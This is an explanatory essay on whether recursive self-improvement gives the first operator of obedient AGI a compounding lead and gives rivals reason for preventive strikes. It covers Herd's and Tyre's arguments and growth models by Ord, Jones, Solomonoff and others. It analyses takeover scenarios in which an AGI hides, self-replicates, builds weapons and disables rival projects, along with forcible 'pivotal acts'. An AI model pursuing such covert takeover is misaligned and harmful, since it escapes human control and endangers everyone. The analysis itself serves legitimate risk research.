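# Compounding leads from recursive self-improvement among rival operators of obedient AGI

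## What is the claim about self-improving AI and first strikes?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Those tasks include AI research, so an AGI could do some or all of the work of building a better AGI, which could then do that work better still. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some writers think RSI could give whoever starts it first a lead that keeps growing until nobody can resist the leader. A few also conclude that rivals who foresee this have reason to attack while they still can.

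The danger in this argument comes from the people who give an AGI its orders. An operator is the person, company or state that instructs an AGI, and an obedient AGI follows those instructions instead of acting on values of its own. Suppose five operators, some of them governments, each have an obedient AGI that can improve itself. Any of them could order their AGI to run hospitals, but they could also order it to hide, make itself smarter and work out how to disable the other four.

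Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), expects the first AGIs to be obedient. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he compares such a system to a good employee, who checks what the boss meant before doing anything large and doesn't take major steps unasked just because they would be good for the boss. Much of the appeal is that the system would stop when told to, since stopping is also an instruction. Developers also wouldn't have to specify human values precisely before launch. Herd already worried that this design might let AGI spread to many owners, and that trying to stop the spread by sabotaging, say, a Chinese project could end in nuclear war.

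### Herd's argument

In August, Herd (2024) devoted a post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, to that worry. He assumes that the technical problem of obedience is solvable and asks what happens next. His reasoning is roughly as follows.

The people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, so they build AGI that takes their orders. Progress from there to superhuman ability is "slow-ish", which in Herd's earlier post meant months or years. During that time, the leading operator could try a "pivotal act", using its AGI to stop anyone else from building one. But an AGI only somewhat beyond human level would have no miracle weapon, so it would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict, and the humans giving the orders might lose their nerve.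 So nobody acts, and more and more operators get AGI capable of recursive self-improvement.

In Herd's scenario, one operator eventually tells its AGI to hide and take over. The AGI builds self-replicating factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and uses them to keep improving its intelligence and weapons until it has a weapon good enough to use. Defence is hard because the attacker chooses the moment. Herd thinks whoever starts first would probably win, because both the intelligence and the weapons would improve "at a fast exponential rate".

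Herd likens the situation to a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the number of players, N, grows. In the textbook version, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S, where T is an operator's payoff from attacking while everyone else holds off, R is the payoff when everyone holds off, P is the payoff when everyone attacks, and S is the payoff from holding off while someone else attacks. The single round matters because players in a repeated game can punish a betrayal later, but an operator who has lost to a superior AGI cannot punish anyone.

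The comparison is loose because prisoners choose at the same moment, whereas Herd's operators win by going first, as in a duel. It is also not clear that T exceeds R. An operator who expects to be rich and safe in a peaceful world may prefer R, and would then attack only out of fear that someone else is about to. Herd seems to accept some of this. When a reader pointed him to a proposal for sharing the gains from AI broadly, he agreed that dividing fast-growing wealth fairly would weaken the urge to strike first, at least while only a few operators hold AGI.

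The argument depends heavily on the number of operators. To use invented figures, if each operator had a 1% chance per year of ordering an all-out attack, independently of the others, five operators would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through twenty years without an attack. Fifty operators would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000). After discussion with readers, Herd thought the world could survive a handful of superhuman AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He notes that the nuclear stand-off has held so far with nine participants.

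Herd changed his mind about the ending in a later edit, writing that the outcome now looked so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before fully RSI-capable AGI spreads, "even if it's risky". The first attack now comes earlier and from the leader, whereas in the original version it came from some reckless latecomer among many operators. Herd hopes for a gentle form of that act, in which the first operators declare a global moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits.

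Herd calls the scenario "frighteningly likely" but says he knows of good arguments that it isn't inevitable. He offers no model or data, and he asks readers to convince him he is wrong. His argument is a chain of steps that each sound plausible, which is a good reason to examine each one.

### Five links

Taken apart, the argument needs the following.

1. RSI accelerates AI progress: each better AI shortens the work of making the next.
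2. A head start then widens, so that the operator who begins first pulls further ahead and the followers never catch up.
3. Bottlenecks do not stop this. A bottleneck is an input that other inputs cannot replace, such as chips, data or slow physical experiments.
4. A large lead in capability turns into a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a superiority sufficient for complete world domination.
5. Rivals foresee all this and strike first.

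The full conclusion, that one operator's lead will become too large to resist and that rivals will go to war to prevent this, requires all five links. If each link had a 70% chance and the links were independent, the conclusion would have about a 17% chance. But they are not independent, because faster RSI makes it more plausible that a head start widens, and a wide enough gap makes a DSA more plausible.

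A government may launch a first strike if it believes links 1 to 4, whether or not they are true, because it acts on its estimate of where a rival's AI is heading. If the links are false, there can still be a war over an advantage nobody was going to get. If they are true but nobody believes them, one operator ends up in control without a war. Evidence about how AI actually improves bears directly only on this second outcome.

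Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly separates the claim that an AI capable of giving a superpower a DSA is possible in principle from the claim that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the investment. He finds the second claim doubtful, partly because so little is known about the conditions and limits of RSI. He argues that a race could still leave both sides worse off, in something like the nuclear stand-off. He also notes that a state that thinks it will probably win the race may still be tempted to strike to minimize its chance of losing.

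Mateusz calls a Chinese attack on the United States on the eve of an American breakthrough "pre-emptive". Strictly, a pre-emptive strike answers an attack that the striker thinks is imminent, while a preventive strike is made now because the striker expects the rival to be much stronger later. Most strikes in this argument are preventive, because the striker fears what the rival will be able to do in a year, though the rival has done nothing yet and may have no plans to. The distinction matters for whether such a strike could be rational, since a state that expects to fall behind has reasons to fight that do not depend on anyone's hostile intent.

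### Where the links come from

The acceleration step in the argument dates to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He added that it would be the last invention humans need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was optimistic, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He does not discuss rival owners of docile machines in the passage on the intelligence explosion.

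The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on whether the leading AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This standard is relative. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Bostrom thought that whether a project could gain such an advantage depended mostly on its lead over the next project, and that a faster takeoff, meaning a faster climb from human-level to far superhuman AI, would increase that lead. Even a rival that begins its climb before the leader finishes could still be far inferior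 when the leader finishes.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added a dissent to the same page. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because owners gain more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them, and that a small group that hoards will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This seems to me a strong argument against a start-up taking over the world but a weaker one against a superpower doing so, because an operator that already had a fifth of world output would need only a fourfold rise to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo (2019), examining whether one project could get that far ahead, summarised a version of the dissent that does apply to superpowers. In that version, sudden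 jumps are very rare, trade and theft keep other projects only slightly behind, and coalitions form to counterbalance the leader.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, would give its holder a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. He mostly discusses leads of one to three years, and says "a lead of mere months could be decisive" only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which months would separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He concludes that the United States must stay ahead. He expects arms control to be unstable because each side would fear the other breaking out of the agreement. He wants to offer China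 a deal once American victory is clear, partly to prevent last-ditch military attempts at sabotage.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" in which automated AI research makes the gap between leader and followers grow ever faster, the leader converts that gap into a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and it then uses or threatens force to shut down every other AI program. They note that the doctrine depends on operators keeping control of what they build. People who expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control agree with much of the forecast about speed but disagree about who ends up in charge.

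### Do the premises contradict each other?

Probably the best early objection to Herd came from a reader who commented on his post. Herd had claimed that a pivotal act would be difficult and that the first operator to attack would probably win. The reader replied that a first attack that wins is a pivotal act, because it has stopped all rivals. So if the first attack wins, a pivotal act cannot be that hard, and if stopping all rivals is too hard, attacking first does not win, because somebody can still build a new AI and displace the attacker.

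Herd conceded that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but replied that an act can succeed and still kill many people. A government that could probably shut down its rivals, but only at a serious risk of nuclear war, might delay, and by the time anyone acts the available methods may be worse. He also suspected that the worst actor would move first, because better people hesitate longer over mass destruction.

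I think the reply saves the argument by changing it. In the original post, AGI spreads partly because stopping it is technically hard. In the reply, AGI spreads because the people able to stop it are unwilling to accept the consequences, and the first strike wins because somebody else is willing. The revised argument is consistent, but it depends on a guess about operators' character. It also requires the odds of a successful attack to be high for a ruthless operator even while they look unacceptable to a scrupulous one.

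People also disagree about whether pivotal acts are a sensible goal. The post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* describes people who think the best or only way to reduce the risk of extinction is to equip one well-intentioned team to shut down all other AGI projects by force, though not necessarily with violence. The post argues that the case for this is flawed and that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it.

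Another reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* disputed the premise that whoever strikes first wins. The reader wrote that biotechnology comes closest to fitting that premise, but that generalizing from it to every other domain is a big leap.

### Tyre's conditions

Herd cites one earlier post as a more systematic version of his logic. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* Eli Tyre sets out what has to be true of weapons and warfare for a pivotal act to be necessary. He had in mind hostile AIs that nobody controls, but the conditions are about the weapons and so apply equally to AIs under orders. As he puts it, conflict between powerful AIs has to settle on some technology that

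- favours the attacker, or favours the more intelligent side over the better-equipped one, and
- is possible to develop and deploy cheaply or quietly.

To explain what it means to favour intelligence, Tyre describes two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less smart AI would need to break even. If it needs only a few, numbers matter more than intelligence, and a slightly smarter rival is no emergency. If no realistic number is enough, a side facing a slightly smarter opponent is already close to losing.

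Whether a ban on a weapon can work depends on the weapon's cost. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but building them takes scarce uranium and a conspicuous industrial effort, so the world has been able to hold the number of nuclear powers to about nine. Tyre argues that if a weapon gave attackers the same advantage but cost only a few hundred dollars, the only option would be to stop people from developing it in the first place.

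Tyre believes that both conditions probably hold, because the defender has to be safe on every front, while the attacker can choose where to strike and needs only one front on which offence or intelligence wins. If no such front exists today, a new generation of AI scientists will develop new technologies within months, which could create one.

In a footnote, Tyre reports a reader's objection that, by this reasoning, Russia should have demolished Ukraine because it had every avenue of attack to choose from, yet it did not. Tyre adds another counterexample, that Germany lost the First World War even though its submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping. He offers two tentative answers. First, aggressors usually want to take things rather than annihilate their targets, and Russia does have weapons that could destroy Ukraine outright. Second, hopelessly one-sided wars tend not to happen or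 not to last, so the wars on record are mostly even contests. He says he is still uncertain what to think.

I think the submarine case is the more damaging of the two. Tyre's reasoning about choice requires that winning on the weakest front wins the war, but the defender often makes up the loss elsewhere. His argument works best for attacks that end the conflict at once, such as a disarming strike or an engineered pandemic, and less well for an advantage in one theatre.

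Tyre also says a pivotal act would be unnecessary if defence holds up, because many AIs of similar strength could jointly defeat an attack by the strongest of them. This works only while the strongest AI is not far ahead of the second strongest. An operator whose lead kept compounding would eventually get too far ahead, even if weapons favoured the defender.

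## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Each improvement to AI speeds up the search for the next one, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one is usually harder to find. The first link, that RSI accelerates AI progress, holds only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty. Several recent models express this condition mathematically.

### The growth rule

Let A stand for how good AI is, on a scale to be settled below, and let dA/dt stand for how fast A is rising at a given moment. The simplest model with feedback is

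dA/dt = k A^r

where k sets the overall speed and the exponent r sets how strongly the present level of A affects its own rise. If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year whatever its level. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

Doubling times show the effect of r most clearly. Solving the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

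| r | Successive doublings (years) | Time for a 1,024-fold rise | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 … | 75 years | percentage growth keeps falling |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | 3.3 years | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 … | just under 2 years | infinite after 2 years |

When r is between 0 and 1, A still gains more each year than the year before, but the gain shrinks as a percentage of A. When r is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the word has only that meaning here.

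Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that their proponents claim only that the curve could fit much of the growth better than an exponential does. Human population growth is a precedent. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. Growth then slowed in the late twentieth century, so the model failed well before its asymptote, but it had fit a very long period of history.

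### Where r comes from

Ord traces the exponent to a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for people working at the same time repeating some of each other's work and having to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff multiplies output by only about 1.6. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling A cuts the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve by about 30%.

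With a fixed research staff, r equals 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth slows. Jones explained centuries of steady technological growth by arguing that better technology had supported a growing population, and so more researchers. Consistent with this, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort.

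AI changes the calculation because software can do the work of the researchers. Suppose AI does research as well as a person, and give A an exact meaning: computational efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power (compute) delivers. The number of AI researchers is then compute times efficiency, L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

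If software improves much faster than new chips arrive, C is roughly constant, and this is the growth rule again with

r = 1 + λ − β

r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of new ideas divides the growth rate by 2^β. With invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. With the two values swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer. Whether progress speeds up or slows down can therefore depend on a fairly small difference between two quantities that are both hard to measure.

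### What A measures

In this derivation, the operator gets more and more copies of a researcher whose ability stays the same. Ord suggests calling the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more productive.

Modelling intelligence itself is harder. People disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to decide what numbers to give them. For example, chess players' Elo ratings are a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. Computer chess has improved roughly linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Ord points out that whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on such a choice of scale,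 but whether it has an asymptote does not, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

Some measures can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake, A becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord says the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is roughly this sort of measure. It estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on METR's kinds of task, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

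### A loop with more than one step

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, treat AI capability as a separate step in the loop. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute required to train a model to a given level. They measure it simply, by the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that time about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

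Existing algorithms affect the search for new ones in two ways. They make further improvements easier or harder to find directly, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. The paper measures the strength of each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in human researchers or chips, when

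(elasticity of algorithmic progress to existing algorithms) + (elasticity of algorithmic progress to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to existing algorithms) > 1

Elasticities multiply round a loop because the percentage change from one step feeds into the next. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI makes algorithmic progress 0.3% faster. Then 1% better algorithms speed up progress by 0.6% through better AI. If the direct effect of existing algorithms adds another 0.3%, the total is 0.9%. Progress speeds up by less than the 1% improvement in algorithms, so percentage growth falls. If 1% more capable AI sped up progress by 0.4% instead, the total would be 1.1% and growth would keep accelerating.

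This sum is r in the growth rule. In the efficiency model, the direct effect of existing algorithms is 1 − β. The indirect effect through the AI workforce is λ × 1, because efficiency raises the number of AI researchers one for one, so r is 1 + λ − β. Writing r as a sum lets researchers try to measure each step separately. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the current total below 1 but rising.

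### Why full automation is not enough

I. J. Good thought his intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, and they argue that this may not happen. Full automation means progress no longer has to wait for people, but it does not change how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, r is 0.8 even with full automation.

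In that case, automation would produce a burst of progress that gradually slowed. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes three months. With r = 0.8, ten doublings, or about a 1,000-fold improvement, take about five years. That is somewhat faster than the 700-fold improvement of the previous seven years. With r = 1.2, ten doublings take about 17 months. An outside observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart at first, since the second doubling would take about 3.4 months with r = 0.8 and 2.6 months with r = 1.2.

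Continued acceleration doesn't require full automation either. The condition depends on how strongly progress responds to better AI, and research that still involves people could respond strongly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold by adapting the reproduction number, which is the number of further cases each case of a disease causes. Its version divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further research gets harder. In the efficiency model, that ratio is λ/β. If the ratio is above 1, an improvement's effect grows with each development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

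Burtsev stresses that no level of capability marks the threshold. AI research could cross it before anyone notices an acceleration, and heavy spending could produce very fast progress while the ratio is still below 1. People can stay involved without weakening the feedback loop much, provided they check and adopt the AI's work quickly. A fully autonomous system could have a weak loop if most of its results fail testing.

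The condition also applies only at a given moment, because elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which would lead to "growth spurts". For example, if training needs two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to about 50, and further improvement can't reduce it below 50. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too. A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. A program that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can at most double its speed.

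Even if the loop keeps accelerating, it might improve only one kind of ability. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, a task where a computer can often check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at such tasks while the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve much more slowly for lack of suitable data. They also note that narrow progress could spill over into broader abilities, for example if an AI optimising for benchmark scores discovered a much more efficient way to learn. This matters for the argument about war because an operator needs more than AI that is excellent at optimising training code to defeat a rival state.

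### Several loops at once

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. But AI could also design better chips, or raise the income that pays for more of them, and feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration separately can sustain it together. In an invented example with two fields, software and chip design, 1% more progress in either field speeds up its own research by 0.7% and the other field's by 0.4%. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both advance by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough.

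*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general version of this, including a loop in which higher economic output finances more research. In its simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of further tasks advances fast enough. Trammell and Korinek are a good deal less optimistic about acceleration in their review. They conclude that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not cause one on its own. In their account, fully automated production, with machines that can make more machines, robustly raises growth a great deal.

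*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It describes its reasoning as qualitative, so the numbers are best read as informed guesses. Chip production has the highest odds but is slow to expand because it involves building factories. A government that fears a sudden breakthrough by a rival would worry most about software, despite its lower odds.

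Burtsev applies similar arithmetic to organisations. Several laboratories, each with an improvement loop too weak to sustain itself, can form a self-amplifying group if improvements pass between them quickly enough. The whole field would share this acceleration, so a laboratory that cut itself off to protect its lead might lose that lead.

### Real loops take time

Ord's main objection concerns the asymptote. Under the growth rule, each improvement instantly makes AI a better researcher, which immediately produces a further improvement. In practice, somebody has to design, train, test and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

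A narrow range of growth rules gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. If dA/dt equals A log(A) instead of a power of A, for example, growth is doubly exponential. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did much to popularise the singularity, thought this form more plausible than the ones with asymptotes. Ord thinks such cases would matter little if improvement were continuous, but in his analysis they become the normal case once he accounts for generation time.

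To see why, set r = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of A = 1. With continuous feedback, A becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose that a new system arrives only once a year and adds A² to the current level. Over the first five years, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, because the multiplier rises every year. But A is always finite, because only a finite number of systems have arrived by any given date and each has added a finite amount. This holds however large the gains become, as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

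Ord's theorem gives the exact condition for an asymptote in a loop with distinct generations. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and
- the improvements, added up over all those generations, exceed every finite limit.

The proof has three cases. If only finitely many generations fit before a date, A is finite at that date. If infinitely many fit but their gains add up to a finite total, A is finite too. If infinitely many fit and their gains add up without limit, A has passed every finite level by then.

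Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the generations shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. The first loop has no asymptote, because its generation times add up to more than any limit. The second has one, because its generation times add up to a finite total while A still grows past any limit.

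Whether growth has an asymptote is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Starting from A = 1, the loop without an asymptote reaches 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, after about two years and one month, a number with more than 600 digits. The loop with an asymptote takes about a hundred years to reach a number that large, and after fifty years A has risen by only about 70. Ord's theorem therefore rules out a particular shape of growth, but it gives no reassurance about speed.

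It also doesn't overturn the condition of Cunningham and colleagues. Growth can still accelerate without outside help when the elasticities add up to more than 1. But an intelligence explosion in their strict sense can't happen unless generation times can approach zero.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a generation takes six months and each one makes AI four times as good, A doubles every three months. If later generations make it 64 times as good, A doubles every month, though a generation still takes six. Shrinking doubling times show only that growth is faster than exponential. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rising from 10% to 20% to 30%. The standard model would imply that A is approaching an asymptote, but if that pattern continued, A would never become infinite.

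Ord adds that, without a strong assumption about the shape of the growth equation, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, though an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for one. He also wants to know whether the elasticity is rising and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments consider requiring the leading laboratories to report these quantities.

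### Solomonoff's example

The classic picture of a loop that does reach an asymptote comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, and Ord retells it in a simplified form. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. When speed doubles, the digital researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

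2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The infinite series adds up to 4, so both conditions of the theorem hold and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. The trouble is that the tenth doubling has to take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, including the time to design the new computers, manufacture them and move the researchers onto them.

In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the halving time would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In his two equations, the artificial research community grows with spending and with the amount of computing a dollar buys, which in turn improves in proportion to the size of the whole community, human and artificial.

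In Solomonoff's model, the computer science community becomes infinite after a finite time at any positive level of spending. If each year's spending would buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at initial prices, the wait is 4.62 years. It is 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from feedback near the end.

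He did not believe in the infinity himself, because he thought that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever, since past declines had depended on one new technology after another. He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 over about eleven years was very likely.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time for all generations can be finite even if each generation isn't half as long as the last. If machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the total is about 1.64 times the length of the first generation. If they are only n times as fast, the total has no limit, so there is no asymptote.

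### The floor

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software scaffold around itself, such as its prompts and tools, in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the training of a large model takes months, and he estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI might shorten each of these a great deal and still leave some minimum that can't be removed.

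If each generation improves AI by a fixed percentage, growth goes through four phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually AI approaches the limits of hardware, algorithms or data, and growth slows. The equations with asymptotes could describe the second phase well and still be wrong about everything after it. The same is true of the six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which are better read as the time by which something outside the model would have intervened.

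If we add a minimum doubling time to Solomonoff's example, growth depends heavily on how short that minimum is. If no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and 3 months each from then on. After five years, computing speed is 512 times its starting value. With a one-month minimum, it is 262,144 times its starting value. Neither figure is a forecast.

Burtsev finds a similar limit in a different model, which is continuous but includes a delay before an improvement leads to better research. Spending more on research speeds up the self-amplification, but only up to a maximum rate that depends on the delay. At that rate, each development cycle multiplies the effect of a small improvement by the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect quadruples in a year. To go faster, an operator would have to shorten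 the cycle or strengthen the feedback, since extra money for research would no longer help.

For rivals, the main effect of a floor is that there is no longer a date by which the leader's AI passes every level of capability. The AI improves at a finite rate at every moment, so an operator a week behind is behind by a finite amount. With an asymptote, that date would exist and could in principle be calculated, and an operator due to get there a week later would be too late.

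That amount could still be very large. Ord notes that RSI would be dangerous even if it only sped up ordinary progress tenfold, since AI would then make a decade of human-paced progress every year. An operator three months behind would be the equivalent of two and a half years behind at the old pace. He expects RSI to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. However, the rival may in time shorten its own generations to the same floor.

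## Does a head start grow or shrink?

An operator's lead can be measured in time or in capability. Its lead in time is how long ago its AI was as good as the follower's is now. Its lead in capability is how many times better its AI is than the follower's. Claims that a head start widens are usually about capability, but a constant lead in time can mean a growing or shrinking lead in capability, depending on how fast AI is improving.

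### One month behind

Suppose two operators each have an AI whose capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = k A^r, with k equal to 1 per year. The leader starts at A = 1. The follower reaches that level a month later and then repeats the leader's path without seeing any of its work. The leader stays one month ahead, and the ratio of their capabilities is the factor by which the leader's AI improved over the past month.

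With t in years since the leader started, A equals 1/(1 − t) if r is 2, e^t if r is 1, and (1 + t/2)² if r is 1/2. Dividing A by its value a month earlier gives the ratio:

| Time since the leader started | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.091 | 1.087 | 1.085 |
| 6 months | 1.167 | 1.087 | 1.070 |
| 11 months | 2 | 1.087 | 1.060 |
| 11.5 months | 3 | 1.087 | 1.059 |
| 12 months | no finite value | 1.087 | 1.058 |
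| 10 years | – | 1.087 | 1.014 |

After one month the three cases look almost the same. With r = 2, the leader reaches 12 at month 11, when the follower is at 6, and 24 two weeks later, when the follower is at 8. With r = 1, the leader stays about 9% better forever. With r = 1/2, the follower is nearly as good after ten years, although it stays just as far behind in time. The difference in A still grows in this case, from about 0.09 at month 1 to 0.5 after ten years, so the two lines on a graph would move apart even as the follower's relative disadvantage shrank.

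For a short lead, the leader's percentage advantage is roughly its growth rate multiplied by the length of the lead. A fixed lead in time therefore gives a growing advantage only while percentage growth is speeding up. If generation times reach a floor and growth settles into a fast exponential, the advantage stops growing, though it may be large by then. With AI that doubles every three months, a one-month lead is a 26% advantage for as long as that pace lasts, and with AI that doubles every month, it puts the leader ahead by a factor of two.

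The example also assumes that both operators have the same k. A follower with fewer chips would probably have a smaller k, in which case its lag measured in time would grow as well.

### What a ceiling does

AI cannot improve forever on fixed hardware. Multiplying the growth rate in the r = 2 case by (1 − A/100) caps A at 100. This barely changes the early months. The leader's ratio to the follower reaches about 2.9 at the end of the first year and peaks at about 5.2 roughly two and a half weeks later, when the leader is at 83.9 and the follower at 16.1. A month after the peak, the follower is at 83.9 and the leader is at almost exactly 100, so the ratio is below 1.2. After one more month they are practically level.

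In this example, the leader's AI is more than twice as good as the follower's for only about two months. A leader that wanted to use this advantage would have to act during that time, and a follower that survived it would no longer be at a disadvantage.

A ceiling may not be permanent, however. Burtsev includes a similar limit in his model but ties it to one research paradigm, so a new architecture or scientific insight could raise it. Each breakthrough could start another burst of growth. If the same operator kept making the breakthroughs, it would get a new window each time. But a follower that had caught up by then would have about as good a chance of making the next breakthrough.

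### Followers who can copy

The follower considered so far discovers everything for itself, but real followers also learn from the leader when its researchers publish, gossip or change jobs. Sometimes they can reconstruct a method from little more than the knowledge that it works. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

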